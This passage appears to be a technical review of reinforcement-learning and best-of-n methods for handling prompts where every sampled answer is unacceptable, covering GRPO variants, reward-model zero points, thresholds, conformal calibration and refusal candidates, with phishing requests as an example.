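With the fixed values, training works almost entirely by lowering token probabilities, which fits Nan and colleagues' observation that training is less stable when penalties are larger relative to the reward. Their method penalizes less and limits how far one update can lower a token's probability. Results got worse when they added four imaginary rewards instead of one, which doubles the penalty in a failing group to −0.71.

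The imaginary reward makes every advantage negative when all rollouts receive the same failing reward, but not always when their failing rewards differ. For example, if the rewards are −10, −10, −10 and −2 and the imaginary reward is +1, the average is −6.2, so the rollout with −2 still gets a positive advantage. CoRPO's minimum baseline would prevent this.

### Why pushing everything down gives no direction

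Like a raised baseline, a penalty on every sample gives the model no information about what to produce instead. Suppose a model writes phishing email A half of the time and phishing email B the other half, and each gets an advantage of −1. Sampling A moves probability to B, and sampling B moves it back to A. The average update is exactly zero, by the same argument that makes a constant baseline harmless. This holds for any number of outputs, as long as everything the model produces is unacceptable and gets the same penalty. Individual updates still change the model at random, which may contribute to the collapses.

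Penalties can still help a model that sometimes succeeds, because they keep it exploring. PSR-NSR did not collapse in every run, and the version in Nan and colleagues' main comparison beat GRPO's overall score on all three maths benchmarks. Feng and colleagues cite work in which training only on wrong answers did better than standard methods when the model had many attempts at each problem.

Nan and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the benefit of including failing groups from that of the rest of their method. The scores summarize how often a 7-billion-parameter maths model solved a problem at least once when given between 1 and 256 attempts.

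| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.33 | 81.04 |
| Imaginary reward, failing groups excluded | 29.56 | 83.85 |
| The same with adjusted clipping | 30.54 | 84.37 |
| The same with failing groups included | 31.28 | 86.09 |

The failing groups added 0.74 points on AIME, a quarter of the total gain, and 1.72 points on AMC, a third of the total gain. The rest came from changes to how the model learned from mixed groups. Both benchmarks are small, so the contribution of the failing groups could partly be chance. DAPO, which discards failing groups, scored 30.27 on AIME and 83.40 on AMC, between GRPO and the full method on both.

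*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that learning better from successes may matter more than changing how training handles failures. It reports an automated search that tried 64 versions of GRPO on a small maths model. The version listed as the best of those that change the handling of failures raised the overall score from 47.8 to 49.9. Another version, which changes how training scales rare successes and also masks invalid outputs, reached 52.5. The search selected versions by this same score, so luck probably inflates both gains.

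The imaginary reward did not improve safety when Chen and colleagues tested Nan and colleagues' method on Qwen3-8B. The average safety error was 16.09%, compared with 15.52% for ordinary GRPO. Two other methods meant to repair weak or missing advantages had errors of 16.10% and 16.54%. These differences are too small to show that the methods did harm, but the results fit the view that a model that rarely answers safely benefits more from a safe example than from a penalty.

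### Ranking the failures

A developer can restore nonzero advantages to the group by giving the failures different rewards, but some failures then get positive advantages.

Feng and colleagues rank failures by the model's own confidence, so they don't need a judge. They measure confidence by the average probability of an answer's tokens (a geometric mean) and give the most confident mistakes the lowest rewards. In a failing group, a rollout with confidence c gets

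reward = −(1/G) · c / (2·c_max − c)

where c_max is the highest confidence in the group. The table works through a group of four wrong answers.

| Confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.250 | −0.120 |
| 0.6 | −0.150 | −0.020 |
| 0.4 | −0.083 | +0.046 |
| 0.2 | −0.036 | +0.094 |

All four rewards are negative, but GRPO subtracts their average, so the two least confident mistakes get positive advantages. Feng and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation in failing groups, and they multiply these groups' influence by 0.25, which keeps the updates small. On a standard maths test, the method raised single-attempt accuracy from 54.1% to 56.6% for the Llama model and from 67.1% to 68.6% for a smaller Qwen model. The method also changes the rewards in mixed groups, but Feng and colleagues report strong gains from applying it to failing groups alone.

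Low confidence doesn't make a wrong answer better. In maths, favouring less likely answers may lead the model to one that works, but with phishing requests it would reinforce the more unusual phishing emails, which could increase the unsafe diversification that Chen and colleagues observed.

When all rollouts in a group are correct or all are wrong, *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model judge to compare their reasoning in pairs. The judge outputs "A", "B" or "tie". Each new rollout is compared only with the current best, median and worst, which takes at most 42 comparisons for 16 rollouts, rather than the 120 needed for a full round-robin. The method then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results and rescales the scores so that the best rollout gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

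The top-ranked failure then gets a positive advantage. In a wholly correct group, the lowest-ranked correct answer likewise gets a negative one.

Rank-based rewards can strongly reinforce a failed rollout. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains models on open-ended tasks, spaces its rewards evenly by rank from 1 to 0 and then normalizes them, so the top four rollouts in any group of eight get advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22. If all eight fail, the best still gets +1.53, which is more than the +1.29 that ordinary GRPO gives each correct answer when three of eight are correct.

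Ranking still improved results in maths and coding, where Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 7.6% over training with the correctness reward alone. Training was also 27% to 41% faster, and generating the rollouts took nearly 50% less computing power. These figures combine wholly wrong and wholly correct groups, so they don't show how much ranking the failures contributed. But it could plausibly help in these domains for the same reason that partial credit sometimes does.

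It is much less clear whether ranking would help with harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues tested maths and coding, and Feng and colleagues tested maths. Ranking phishing emails by quality would reinforce the most effective one, while ranking them by harm would reinforce the vaguest, and neither would necessarily lead to a refusal. For prompts that almost never get a safe answer, Chen and colleagues' results make a safe reference response better supported than ranking, even if it accounts for only part of Beacon's improvement.

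## Letting the judge reject every candidate, and setting the threshold

A system can withhold a pool of unacceptable candidates only if its judge can reject every candidate. This requires scores with a meaningful zero, which comparisons between candidates don't provide, and a threshold that still works when applied to the highest of many scores.

### How rejections supply the missing zero

Rho and Lee propose collecting data in which an annotator sees the candidates for a prompt and either picks the best one or rejects them all. The reward model treats rejection as one more option with a fixed score of zero, much as economists model shoppers who may leave without buying anything.

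The model assumes that an annotator's opinion of each option is its score plus random noise, and that the annotator chooses the option with the highest total:

opinion of candidate i = Rᵢ + εᵢ

opinion of rejecting everything = 0 + ε₀

The noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). To find out how often candidate i wins, take the probability density for its total being t and multiply it by the chance that every other total is lower. The product is

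e^(Rᵢ) · e^(−t) · exp(−S · e^(−t)), where S = 1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(Rₙ)

The 1 in S comes from the rejection option, because e⁰ = 1. Integrating over all values of t gives the choice probabilities:

P(picks candidate i) = e^(Rᵢ) / S

P(rejects all) = 1 / S

Dividing the first by the second leaves e^(Rᵢ), so

Rᵢ = ln( P(picks candidate i) / P(rejects all) )

The right-hand side contains only frequencies that a developer can observe, so no free constant remains, unlike with ordinary comparison data.

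| Pool | Picks A | Picks B | Rejects both | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two phishing emails | 10% | 5% | 85% | −2.1 | −2.8 |
| Two good answers | 60% | 30% | 10% | +1.8 | +1.1 |

In both pools, annotators who pick an answer choose A twice as often as B. A Bradley–Terry model uses only this ratio, so it fits both pools identically. Including the rejections places both answers' scores below zero in one pool and above zero in the other.

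Rejections also change how the reward model learns. When an annotator picks A, training raises A's score and lowers B's, as usual. When the annotator rejects both, training lowers both scores, each in proportion to the model's predicted chance that an annotator would pick that response.

### What a score above zero means

For a single candidate, the chance of acceptance is e^R / (1 + e^R), which is 50% when R = 0. A positive score therefore means only that annotators would accept the answer more often than they would reject it. That may be enough for a film recommendation, but a company might want to withhold any email that more than a tenth of its reviewers would reject. The company would then need a threshold of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

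What a score of zero means also depends on how strict annotators are about each prompt. Rho and Lee expect annotators to reject more readily when a question demands precision than when it calls for creative writing, and they build this into the model. The standard still doesn't depend on the other candidates, but it is only as good as the instructions annotators follow. If annotators judge phishing emails by how well they are written, polished ones can score above zero.

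Developers can also move the zero by accident. Suppose annotators reject both responses in 60% of cases and pick each response in 20%. A developer who rebalances the data so that each outcome makes up a third of it adds

ln(0.333/0.2) − ln(0.333/0.6) = 1.1

to every score. A response that belongs at −1 then gets +0.1 and counts as acceptable. Rho and Lee warn against this rebalancing, and treat a high rejection rate as a sign that the developer should improve the model that writes the responses. Deleting all the rejections, as the makers of HelpSteer2-Preference did, is the extreme case, in which the data no longer determine a zero at all.

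### An earlier zero from safety labels

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had already found another way to set the zero point in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a "cost model" that scores how harmful a response is, with positive costs for unsafe responses and negative costs for safe ones. Their annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness.

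For a pair in which annotators consider A more harmful than B, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(C_A − C_B) − log σ(s_A · C_A) − log σ(s_B · C_B)

where C is the cost, σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison. The other two anchor the scale.

Dai and colleagues interpret these anchoring terms as comparisons with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that A is more harmful than this response is σ(C_A − 0), or σ(C_A). An "unsafe" label records A as the more harmful of the two, and a "safe" label records it as the less harmful. Nobody has to write the boundary response, because the comparison uses only its cost.

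With a single candidate, this is mathematically the same as Rho and Lee's rejection option, but with two, the annotations provide different information. Safety labels cover both responses, and the ranking shows which is worse even when both are unsafe. In Rho and Lee's format, an annotator who picks A doesn't say whether B was acceptable, and one who rejects both doesn't rank them. However, their format requires only one decision per pool.

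In the first of three rounds of training, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe, but put only 74.5% of pairs in the right order. In the third round, the figures were 85.9% and 74.2%. Some pairs are presumably very close, so the two tasks aren't equally hard. Still, the figures suggest that a judge can be better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones than at ranking responses.

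Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can make a safe response score as unsafe. K responses to a prompt produce K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels. In their example, one safe response has a cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently judge another safe response slightly more harmful. They calculate that with about five responses, the comparisons outweigh the labels and give the second response a cost of +0.1, which marks it as unsafe.

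That calculation doesn't match the loss above, which includes both labels with every comparison, so there are never more comparisons than labels. If the first response stays at −0.9, the loss is lowest when the second has a cost of −0.45, which still counts as safe. The cost model makes mistakes in practice. Pandit and colleagues list a harmless answer about lock picking that received a cost of +0.80, and they suspect the model reacts to alarming keywords.

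They replace the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. But when Dai and colleagues trained a language model with a plain safety classifier, harm fell much less than it did with their cost model. A developer may therefore want to use the rankings for training, where the size of a difference matters, and the labels to decide whether to return an answer.

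A well-placed zero helps only if the system is allowed to reject every candidate. Pandit and colleagues also use their classifier in best-of-n, where they subtract a penalty from the reward of any candidate whose cost exceeds a limit. They prove that if at least one candidate is safe, a large enough penalty keeps the winner's cost within, or very close to, the limit. If none is safe, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the rule still returns the candidate with the highest penalized score.

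### Why the choice model expects fewer rejections from larger pools

Under Rho and Lee's formula, rejection oddly becomes less likely as more bad candidates are added to the pool. If each of n candidates has a score of −2, the chance of rejection is 1 / (1 + n · e^(−2)).

| Candidates, all at −2 | Predicted chance that the annotator rejects them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 8 | 48% |
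| 32 | 19% |

According to the model, an annotator shown 32 bad answers would usually accept one. Each candidate's score gets its own independent random noise, so a larger pool is more likely to contain one that appeals to the annotator by luck. With Gumbel noise, n candidates with the same score are together as attractive as one candidate whose score is higher by ln n. Since ln 32 is about 3.5, 32 candidates that each score −2 are together as attractive as one that scores +1.5.

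This could be realistic if the candidates differed a lot and annotators had varied tastes. It is wrong for 32 near-copies of a phishing email, because an annotator who objects to one will object to all of them. The noise terms for these emails are correlated, but the formula treats them as independent. It relies on what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of picking a given candidate over rejecting everything don't change when other candidates join the pool. Rho and Lee consider this a tolerable approximation for their purposes but say correlated candidates would need a richer model of the noise.

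The predictions in the table don't directly affect which answers the system returns, because it checks the winner's score, not the pool's predicted rejection rate. The assumption matters when a developer fits the model to annotators' choices. Suppose annotators accept an answer 88% of the time when they see it alone. Its score is ln(0.88/0.12), or about +2.0. If they see eight near-copies of that answer and again accept one 88% of the time, each copy wins 11% of the time and its fitted score is ln(0.11/0.12), or about −0.1, so the same good answer now counts as unacceptable.

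Rho and Lee avoid large pools in their training data by using two responses per prompt. Dai and colleagues labelled each response separately, which avoids the problem altogether.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens as n grows

Even with a correct zero, best-of-n puts pressure on any fixed threshold. Suppose unacceptable candidates have a true score of −1, and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. One candidate in this group has a 16% chance of scoring above zero by mistake. For a failing pool of n, the chance that at least one does is

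1 − 0.84ⁿ

When every candidate is unacceptable, the chance that at least one passes the threshold is 50% for four candidates and 94% for 16. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but best-of-n returns the highest-scoring candidate, so one large scoring error is enough for an unacceptable output to be accepted.

To keep the chance at 16%, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 0.73 for pools of four and 1.30 for pools of 16. A higher threshold also rejects more good answers. If acceptable candidates score +1 on average with the same spread, raising the threshold from 0 to 1.30 cuts each one's chance of passing from 84% to 38%.

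The judge's errors on similar candidates may well be correlated. If it overrates a certain style of phishing email, it will overrate all the emails in that style, and the false acceptance rate will grow more slowly with n than it would if the errors were independent. If the judge's error is the same for every candidate, the rate stays at 16% for any n, so a larger n is no reason to raise the threshold, but adding candidates wouldn't reveal the error.

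### When more candidates stop adding false acceptances

A pool that gets larger is also more likely to contain an acceptable candidate, which can beat the overrated ones. Rho and Lee argue that for hard prompts the overrated ones matter more. They split the false acceptance rate by the number of acceptable candidates in the pool:

P(false acceptance) = Σₖ P(k acceptable candidates) · P(false acceptance, given k)

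If the number of acceptable candidates, k, is fixed, going from n to n + 1 candidates adds an unacceptable one. The new candidate either leaves the winner in place or replaces it by scoring higher. Neither can turn a false acceptance into a correct outcome, so the second factor never falls as n grows. The first factor shifts towards pools with more acceptable candidates, but very slowly if p, the chance that a candidate is acceptable, is close to zero. Rho and Lee conclude that the false acceptance rate rises with n when p is small and n is "not sufficiently large".

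Those two conditions are stricter than they sound. Suppose the same judge has a 16% chance of overrating each unacceptable candidate, and an acceptable candidate always wins if there is one. The false acceptance rate is (1 − p)ⁿ · (1 − 0.84ⁿ).

| Chance p that a candidate is acceptable | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 16% | 48% | 69% | 80% | 72% |
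| 5% | 15% | 41% | 50% | 41% | 19% |

At p = 5%, Rho and Lee's own cut-off for a hard prompt, the rate peaks at about nine candidates and then falls. The harm from each extra candidate shrinks as the pool grows, because most large pools already contain an overrated one. The benefit of finding an acceptable candidate can therefore matter even when p is small, although Rho and Lee treat it as negligible because it is proportional to p. The rate keeps rising indefinitely only when p = 0.

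The assumption that an acceptable candidate always wins is optimistic, because a noisy judge will sometimes prefer an unacceptable one that it overrates. The rate then peaks later. If overrated answers have the highest scores in the tail, as in some of the settings that Yano and colleagues studied, it may not fall much.

### A threshold that rises with the pool

Rho and Lee set their threshold so that the best of n responses to a hard prompt is no more likely to pass than a single response would be with a threshold of zero. They first collect many reward scores on hard prompts. Let F(r) be the share of these scores that are at or below r. If scores are independent, the chance that all n are at or below a threshold τₙ is F(τₙ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to F(0) and solving gives

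τₙ = F⁻¹( F(0)^(1/n) )

where F⁻¹ finds the score at a given percentile. They never let the threshold fall below zero.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 scores from hard prompts, of which 100 are above zero. Then F(0) is 0.995. For n = 16, the required percentile is 0.995^(1/16), or 99.969%, so the threshold lies just below the six highest scores. For n = 32, it lies just below the three highest. In general, about 100/n of the scores are above the threshold, and a few unusual responses can change the threshold a lot.

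Rho and Lee's definition of a hard prompt makes thresholds this far out in the tail hard to avoid. They generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and used a binomial test, at a significance level of 1%, to find prompts with a true p below 5%. A prompt qualifies as hard only if at most one of its 150 responses scores above zero, so F(0) is at least 99.3%.

The definition also relies on the reward model's scores. If the model overrates a whole category of bad answers, prompts that produce them will seem to have many acceptable responses and won't count as hard. The calibration then leaves out the prompts on which the judge is most often wrong. The method corrects for the number of candidates but cannot detect bias in the judge, because it never compares the scores with true labels.

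Rho and Lee use the thresholds in a batch-by-batch procedure they call "best of mini-N in-loop". With a budget of 32 candidates in two batches, it works like this:

1. The model writes 16 candidates, and the reward model scores them.
2. If the best score is above 0.599, the threshold for 16 candidates, the system returns that candidate and stops.
3. Otherwise, the model writes 16 more.
4. If the best of all 32 is above 0.748, the threshold for 32 candidates, the system returns it.
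5. If not, the system can reject the whole pool or return the best candidate anyway.

A candidate that scores 0.70 is good enough in the first batch but not in the second, because a high score is weaker evidence when it comes from more attempts. The developer chooses the last step, and only the first option allows the rule to reject every candidate. The developer can also keep the threshold at zero for every batch, which saves time by stopping at the first batch with an answer that seems acceptable.

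Checking after each batch gives bad answers more than one chance to pass, which the formula doesn't account for. The threshold for 32 candidates is right for a single check on all 32. With two batches, the 16 new candidates in the second check add about half the target risk to the risk from the first check. The total chance of a bad answer passing on a hard prompt is therefore about 1.5 times the target with two batches, and about 2.7 times with eight batches of four.

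### What the film-review test found

Rho and Lee tested the guardrail in the same film-review experiment where false acceptances rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32. A language model with only 270 million parameters had to continue each review in a positive tone. With two batches of 16, the guardrail cut the 210 false acceptances by 70%, to 63, while the mean true reward fell from 0.486 to 0.466.

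The full counts show a much larger cost than the mean does.

| Winner | Best of 32, threshold 0 | Guardrail, two batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, passed | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable, passed | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable, rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable, rejected | 177 | 336 |

The guardrail rejected about a third of the acceptable winners, compared with 5% at a threshold of zero. It passed a winner in 56% of cases, down from 87%. Part of the 70% reduction therefore comes from returning fewer answers. Among the answers that passed, the share that was unacceptable fell from 12.0% to 5.6%, a reduction of about half. (Rho and Lee describe a test on 1,000 prompts, but the counts add up to 2,000 for each method, so the proportions are safer to use than the totals.)

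Without any threshold, users would also get the 177 winners in the last row of the first column. In that sense the baseline is worse than the headline comparison suggests. Users would get 387 unacceptable outputs with no threshold, 210 with a threshold of zero and 63 with the guardrail. The experiment doesn't compare the guardrail with a single higher threshold, such as 0.6 for every pool size, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from adjusting the threshold to n.

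Another limitation is that the annotators were simulated. Their choices came from sentiment scores between −1 and +1 plus independent Gumbel noise, as the reward model assumes, so the experiment doesn't test whether people choose this way.

The simulated annotators were also very lenient. Under the choice formula, an annotator who sees two responses with the worst possible score, −1, rejects both only 58% of the time. A threshold of 0.748 is strict on this scale, where no true score exceeds 1 and anything above 0 counts as acceptable. This strictness probably explains why the guardrail rejected many of the good answers it did.

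The result supports the narrow claim that raising the threshold can reduce false acceptances when the reward model has a meaningful zero. Harmful requests are harder to handle for at least two reasons. The judge may make the same error on several candidates, and users who want a harmful answer can look for prompts that cause such errors.

### Thresholds from a prompt's own scores

Several methods for saving computation also stop when a candidate's score passes a threshold, but most set that threshold relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) explain in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* that typical reward scores differ so much between prompts that one fixed threshold would be easy to reach on some and impossible on others.

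Their benchmark is the 99th percentile of the scores the model would get on the prompt at hand, which the system estimates as it generates. They convert a score v into an "acceptance rate" by comparing it with the benchmark κ:

acceptance rate = min( 2 / (1 + e^(κ − v)), 1 )

A response at the benchmark gets 1, and a response 0.2 points below it gets 0.90. The developer can set the system to stop at a target rate, such as 0.9. For targets of 0.75 and above, this method matched the quality of ordinary best-of-n while generating 15% to 35% fewer responses.

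The acceptance rate depends on how a response scores relative to the model's other responses to the same prompt, although Kalayci and colleagues describe it as roughly the chance that a user would accept the response. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt shifts the benchmark by the same amount, so the rate stays the same. If a model writes only phishing emails, one in a hundred still reaches the 99th percentile and gets an acceptance rate of 1.

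Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, replace each score with its rank among possible responses to the same prompt, defined as the chance that a new response would score lower. The best of n candidates has an average rank of n/(n + 1) on every prompt, or 0.80 for four candidates and 0.94 for 16. Four phishing emails therefore have the same expected best rank as four excellent answers. Their system generates a second batch only if the best rank in the first is below a threshold, which is lower when the server is slow.

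Both methods decide whether another sample is worth generating, as they were designed to. Neither can reject a whole pool, because some answers always score above a percentile of their own prompt's scores. Rho and Lee also use percentiles as thresholds, but they take them from other prompts and from scores with a fixed zero, so every answer to a new prompt can fall short. Jacobson and colleagues note that when rewards measure correctness in maths or code, scores are already comparable across prompts and a developer can use them directly.

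### Conformal calibration

A developer with labelled examples can set the threshold from the errors the system makes. Conformal calibration does this in a way that bounds the error rate on new prompts without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. Suppose the aim is to return an unacceptable answer on at most 5% of prompts, and there are 999 prompts for calibration:

1. The system runs best-of-16 on each prompt and records the winner's score.
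2. People or tests label each winner as acceptable or unacceptable.
3. The developer lists the scores of the unacceptable winners from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the 50th.
4. For a new prompt, the system returns the winner only if its score is above the threshold.

At most 49 of the 999 calibration prompts then produce a false acceptance. With m calibration prompts and a target α, the general condition is

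(false acceptances + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 accounts for the new prompt. The system falsely accepts the new prompt's winner only if that winner is unacceptable and has one of the 50 highest scores among the unacceptable winners of all 1,000 prompts. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the others, each of the 1,000 was equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of a false acceptance is at most 50 in 1,000.

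This procedure accounts for the size of the pool because each calibration score is already the highest of 16. If the developer changes n, the model or the judge, they have to calibrate again. The procedure also works with any score, including one from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. If the score's level is only weakly related to quality, the bound still holds, but the threshold has to be high and the system rejects many good answers.

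The proof needs two properties, which *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) sets out for a related method. The calibration and new prompts must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and the risk must not increase as the threshold rises. The risk condition holds here, since a higher threshold can only remove false acceptances. Exchangeability can easily fail for harmful requests, because attackers choose prompts that get past the judge, and no calibration set can represent attacks that nobody has tried. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly tunes its threshold on held-out data but claims no guarantee if the prompts change.

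The 5% is also an average over prompts. If a tenth of the prompts concern medicine, half of those could get an unacceptable answer as long as no other prompt did. The bound also applies only to errors as the labels define them, and the labels may be wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) says in its full title that the labels set the reported risk for a system that writes database queries.

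Another choice is which error rate to bound. The procedure above limits the chance that the system returns an unacceptable answer to a prompt. If it answers only 10% of prompts, half of those answers could be bad without breaking the 5% limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among returned answers is more useful, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also targets it. With the guardrail in Rho and Lee's test, 3.2% of all prompts received an unacceptable answer, and 5.6% of returned answers were unacceptable. The error rate among returned answers is harder to bound because it can rise with the threshold if the highest scores belong to bad answers.

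Either guarantee can require many rejections. If a share μ of winners is unacceptable, at most 1 − μ of prompts can get a good answer. Keeping the error rate among returned answers at α then means rejecting at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all prompts, a limit that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* attributes to Kotte. With μ = 40% and α = 5%, the system has to reject 37% of prompts even with a perfect judge. For Rho and Lee's guardrail, where about 20% of winners were unacceptable and 5.6% of returned answers were, the minimum is 15%. The guardrail rejected 44%, and most of the difference comes from the reward model's difficulty in separating good answers from bad ones.

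When the signal is weak enough, calibration can flag everything. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) studies systems that return a set of sampled answers and can attach a label indicating that the correct answer may not be among them. In 24 of 29 test settings, with a fixed number of samples, the calibrated rule attached the label to every set. This met its coverage target, but a label on every set doesn't help a user tell which sets lack a correct answer.

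## Putting a refusal or an abstention among the candidates

A system can also withhold bad answers without a separately calibrated threshold. The developer adds a refusal such as "I can't help with that", or an abstention such as "I don't know", to the pool of candidates, and the judge picks the winner as usual. The developer can use a fixed sentence or prompt the model to write one for each request.

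A refusal is an acceptable response to a harmful request, so including one in the pool guarantees an acceptable candidate, though the judge still has to choose it.

### The refusal's score becomes the threshold

Call the refusal y₀. Best-of-n then returns an answer only if

highest r(x, yᵢ) > r(x, y₀)

Including a refusal among the candidates is a threshold rule, with the threshold set at the judge's score for the refusal. Because the refusal responds to the same prompt as the other candidates, adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores doesn't change which candidate wins. The rule therefore works with a reward model trained only on comparisons, and even with a pairwise judge that gives no scores. But the judge has to rank refusals correctly against answers, and a reward model may not learn to do this if its training data contain few such comparisons.

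The three phishing emails from earlier scored 2.1, 1.4 and 0.7. Suppose another user asks how to recognise a phishing email, and the model writes three good answers that get the same scores.

| Score of the refusal | Request for a phishing email | Question about recognising one |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Refusal wins (correct) | Refusal wins (wrong) |
| 1.0 | Polished phishing email wins (wrong) | Best answer wins (correct) |

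Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score of 2.5 for the refusal means a rater would prefer it to the top answer 60% of the time, and a score of 1.0 means 25%. Refusing the question about recognising phishing is over-refusal, which means declining a request the system should have answered. The judge has to score the same refusal higher for the harmful request than for this one, because any single score would lead to the wrong choice on one of them.

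A developer can make the system more cautious by adding a bonus to the refusal's score. With a bonus of 2.2, an answer wins only if raters would prefer it to the refusal at least 90% of the time. But if the refusal scores 1.0 for both requests, any bonus large enough to block the phishing email also blocks the good answers. And as with any fixed threshold, a larger pool of bad answers is more likely to contain one that the judge overrates.

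In a knockout tournament, the refusal's chance of winning depends on when it enters. Suppose a pairwise judge prefers the refusal to any phishing email 90% of the time, with independent errors. In a bracket with seven emails, the refusal has to win three matches, which happens 73% of the time. If it faces only the winning email, the system refuses 90% of the time. That email may be harder to beat than the others, but a single comparison at the end gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake.

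### How judges score refusals

People who use chatbots seldom vote for refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared users' votes on 49,938 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses with the verdicts of two language-model judges. A classifier sorted the responses into ordinary answers, answers with disclaimers, "ethical" refusals that cite harm or norms, and "technical" refusals that cite a limitation, such as having no real-time data.

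GPT-4o picked the ethical refusal in 31% of comparisons, while users picked it in only 8%. Part of that gap comes from ties, which users declared in 41% of these comparisons and GPT-4o in 19%. The win rates below exclude ties.

| Type of response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

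Both models were more favourable to ethical refusals than users were, but they still preferred the other response most of the time. If they did the same on harmful requests, a refusal candidate would usually lose. The data don't show whether they did, because harmful requests are mixed with harmless ones, and a refusal should lose to a good answer to a harmless one.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, took neutral requests, such as one for classic jokes, and gave the user either a benign or a malicious motive. Five reward models and GPT-4o then scored several kinds of response, from a flat refusal to a full answer. When the motive was malicious, most of the reward models switched from favouring full or partial answers to favouring refusals. Adding a refusal to the candidates is useful only if the judge makes the same switch.

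The result was less reassuring for a second set of requests, which looked harmful. Two of the reward models ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, so a refusal would rarely win with either. However, the definition of a full answer required it to maintain ethical standards, so these rankings don't show that either model would rank a working phishing email first.

Zheng and colleagues also had 480 people in the United States rate responses while playing a user with a benign or a malicious motive. The participants preferred full answers in both roles. A reward model trained on users' votes alone may therefore score refusals too low on harmful requests. To avoid this, a developer would need raters who follow a safety policy instead.

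Cautious language can also mislead a judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu prompt that asked how to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission. One model listed the steps and added a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the response because of that section. A judge could rank a harmful answer with a similar section above a plain refusal. This is only one example, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several kinds of bias.

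### Bare refusals, explanations and partial answers

The wording of the added candidate affects its score, and therefore the threshold. Three common forms are:

- a bare refusal, such as "I can't answer that";
- an explained refusal, which gives the reason for declining;
- a safe partial answer, which gives general information about the topic but nothing the user could act on.

A bare refusal may lose points because it is short. In Pasch's regressions, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a chance of winning that was 6 percentage points higher when GPT-4o was the judge, 11 points higher with users and 14 points higher with Llama 3 70B.

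An explained refusal is longer than a bare one and can cite the harm, so a language-model judge may rate it higher. A model that writes its own refusal will probably produce this kind, since most of the models examined in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) justified their refusals on ethical grounds. Users may rate it lower than the judge does. Pasch found that they punish ethical refusals more than technical ones, although studies cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that they generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives to bare ones.

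The reward models' rankings differed most from users' ratings on partial answers. Zheng and colleagues' participants rated these well above the other ways of declining, and partial answers reduced helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal did. The reward models often ranked them last. A partial answer has neither the detail of a full answer nor an explicit refusal, so a judge that rewards either could give it a low score. As a candidate, it might then lose to the harmful answers it was meant to replace.

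A developer can test several wordings of the refusal on labelled harmful and harmless requests and keep the one that outscores the candidate answers to harmful requests but not to harmless ones. If the developer added all the wordings to the pool, an answer would have to outscore every one of them to be selected, which would block more harmful answers but also cause more over-refusal.

### When the judge compares answers with "I don't know"

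An abstention should rank above a false answer and below a correct one, so the judge has to distinguish correct answers from false ones. Suppose the prompt asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, and "I don't know" is added to a set of candidates that all give dates. A judge that doesn't detect the false premise may still choose a fluent paragraph that gives the date as 1935.

Pasch's results on technical refusals are the closest available evidence on how judges treat admissions of ignorance. After controls for length and other factors, technical refusals were 20 percentage points less likely to win than ordinary answers when users or GPT-4o judged, and 29 points less likely when Llama 3 70B did. Both models penalised them more than ethical refusals. Pasch didn't check whether the competing answers were true, and some of these losses were probably deserved. But a judge that generally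 penalises "I can't answer" would make abstention candidates ineffective.

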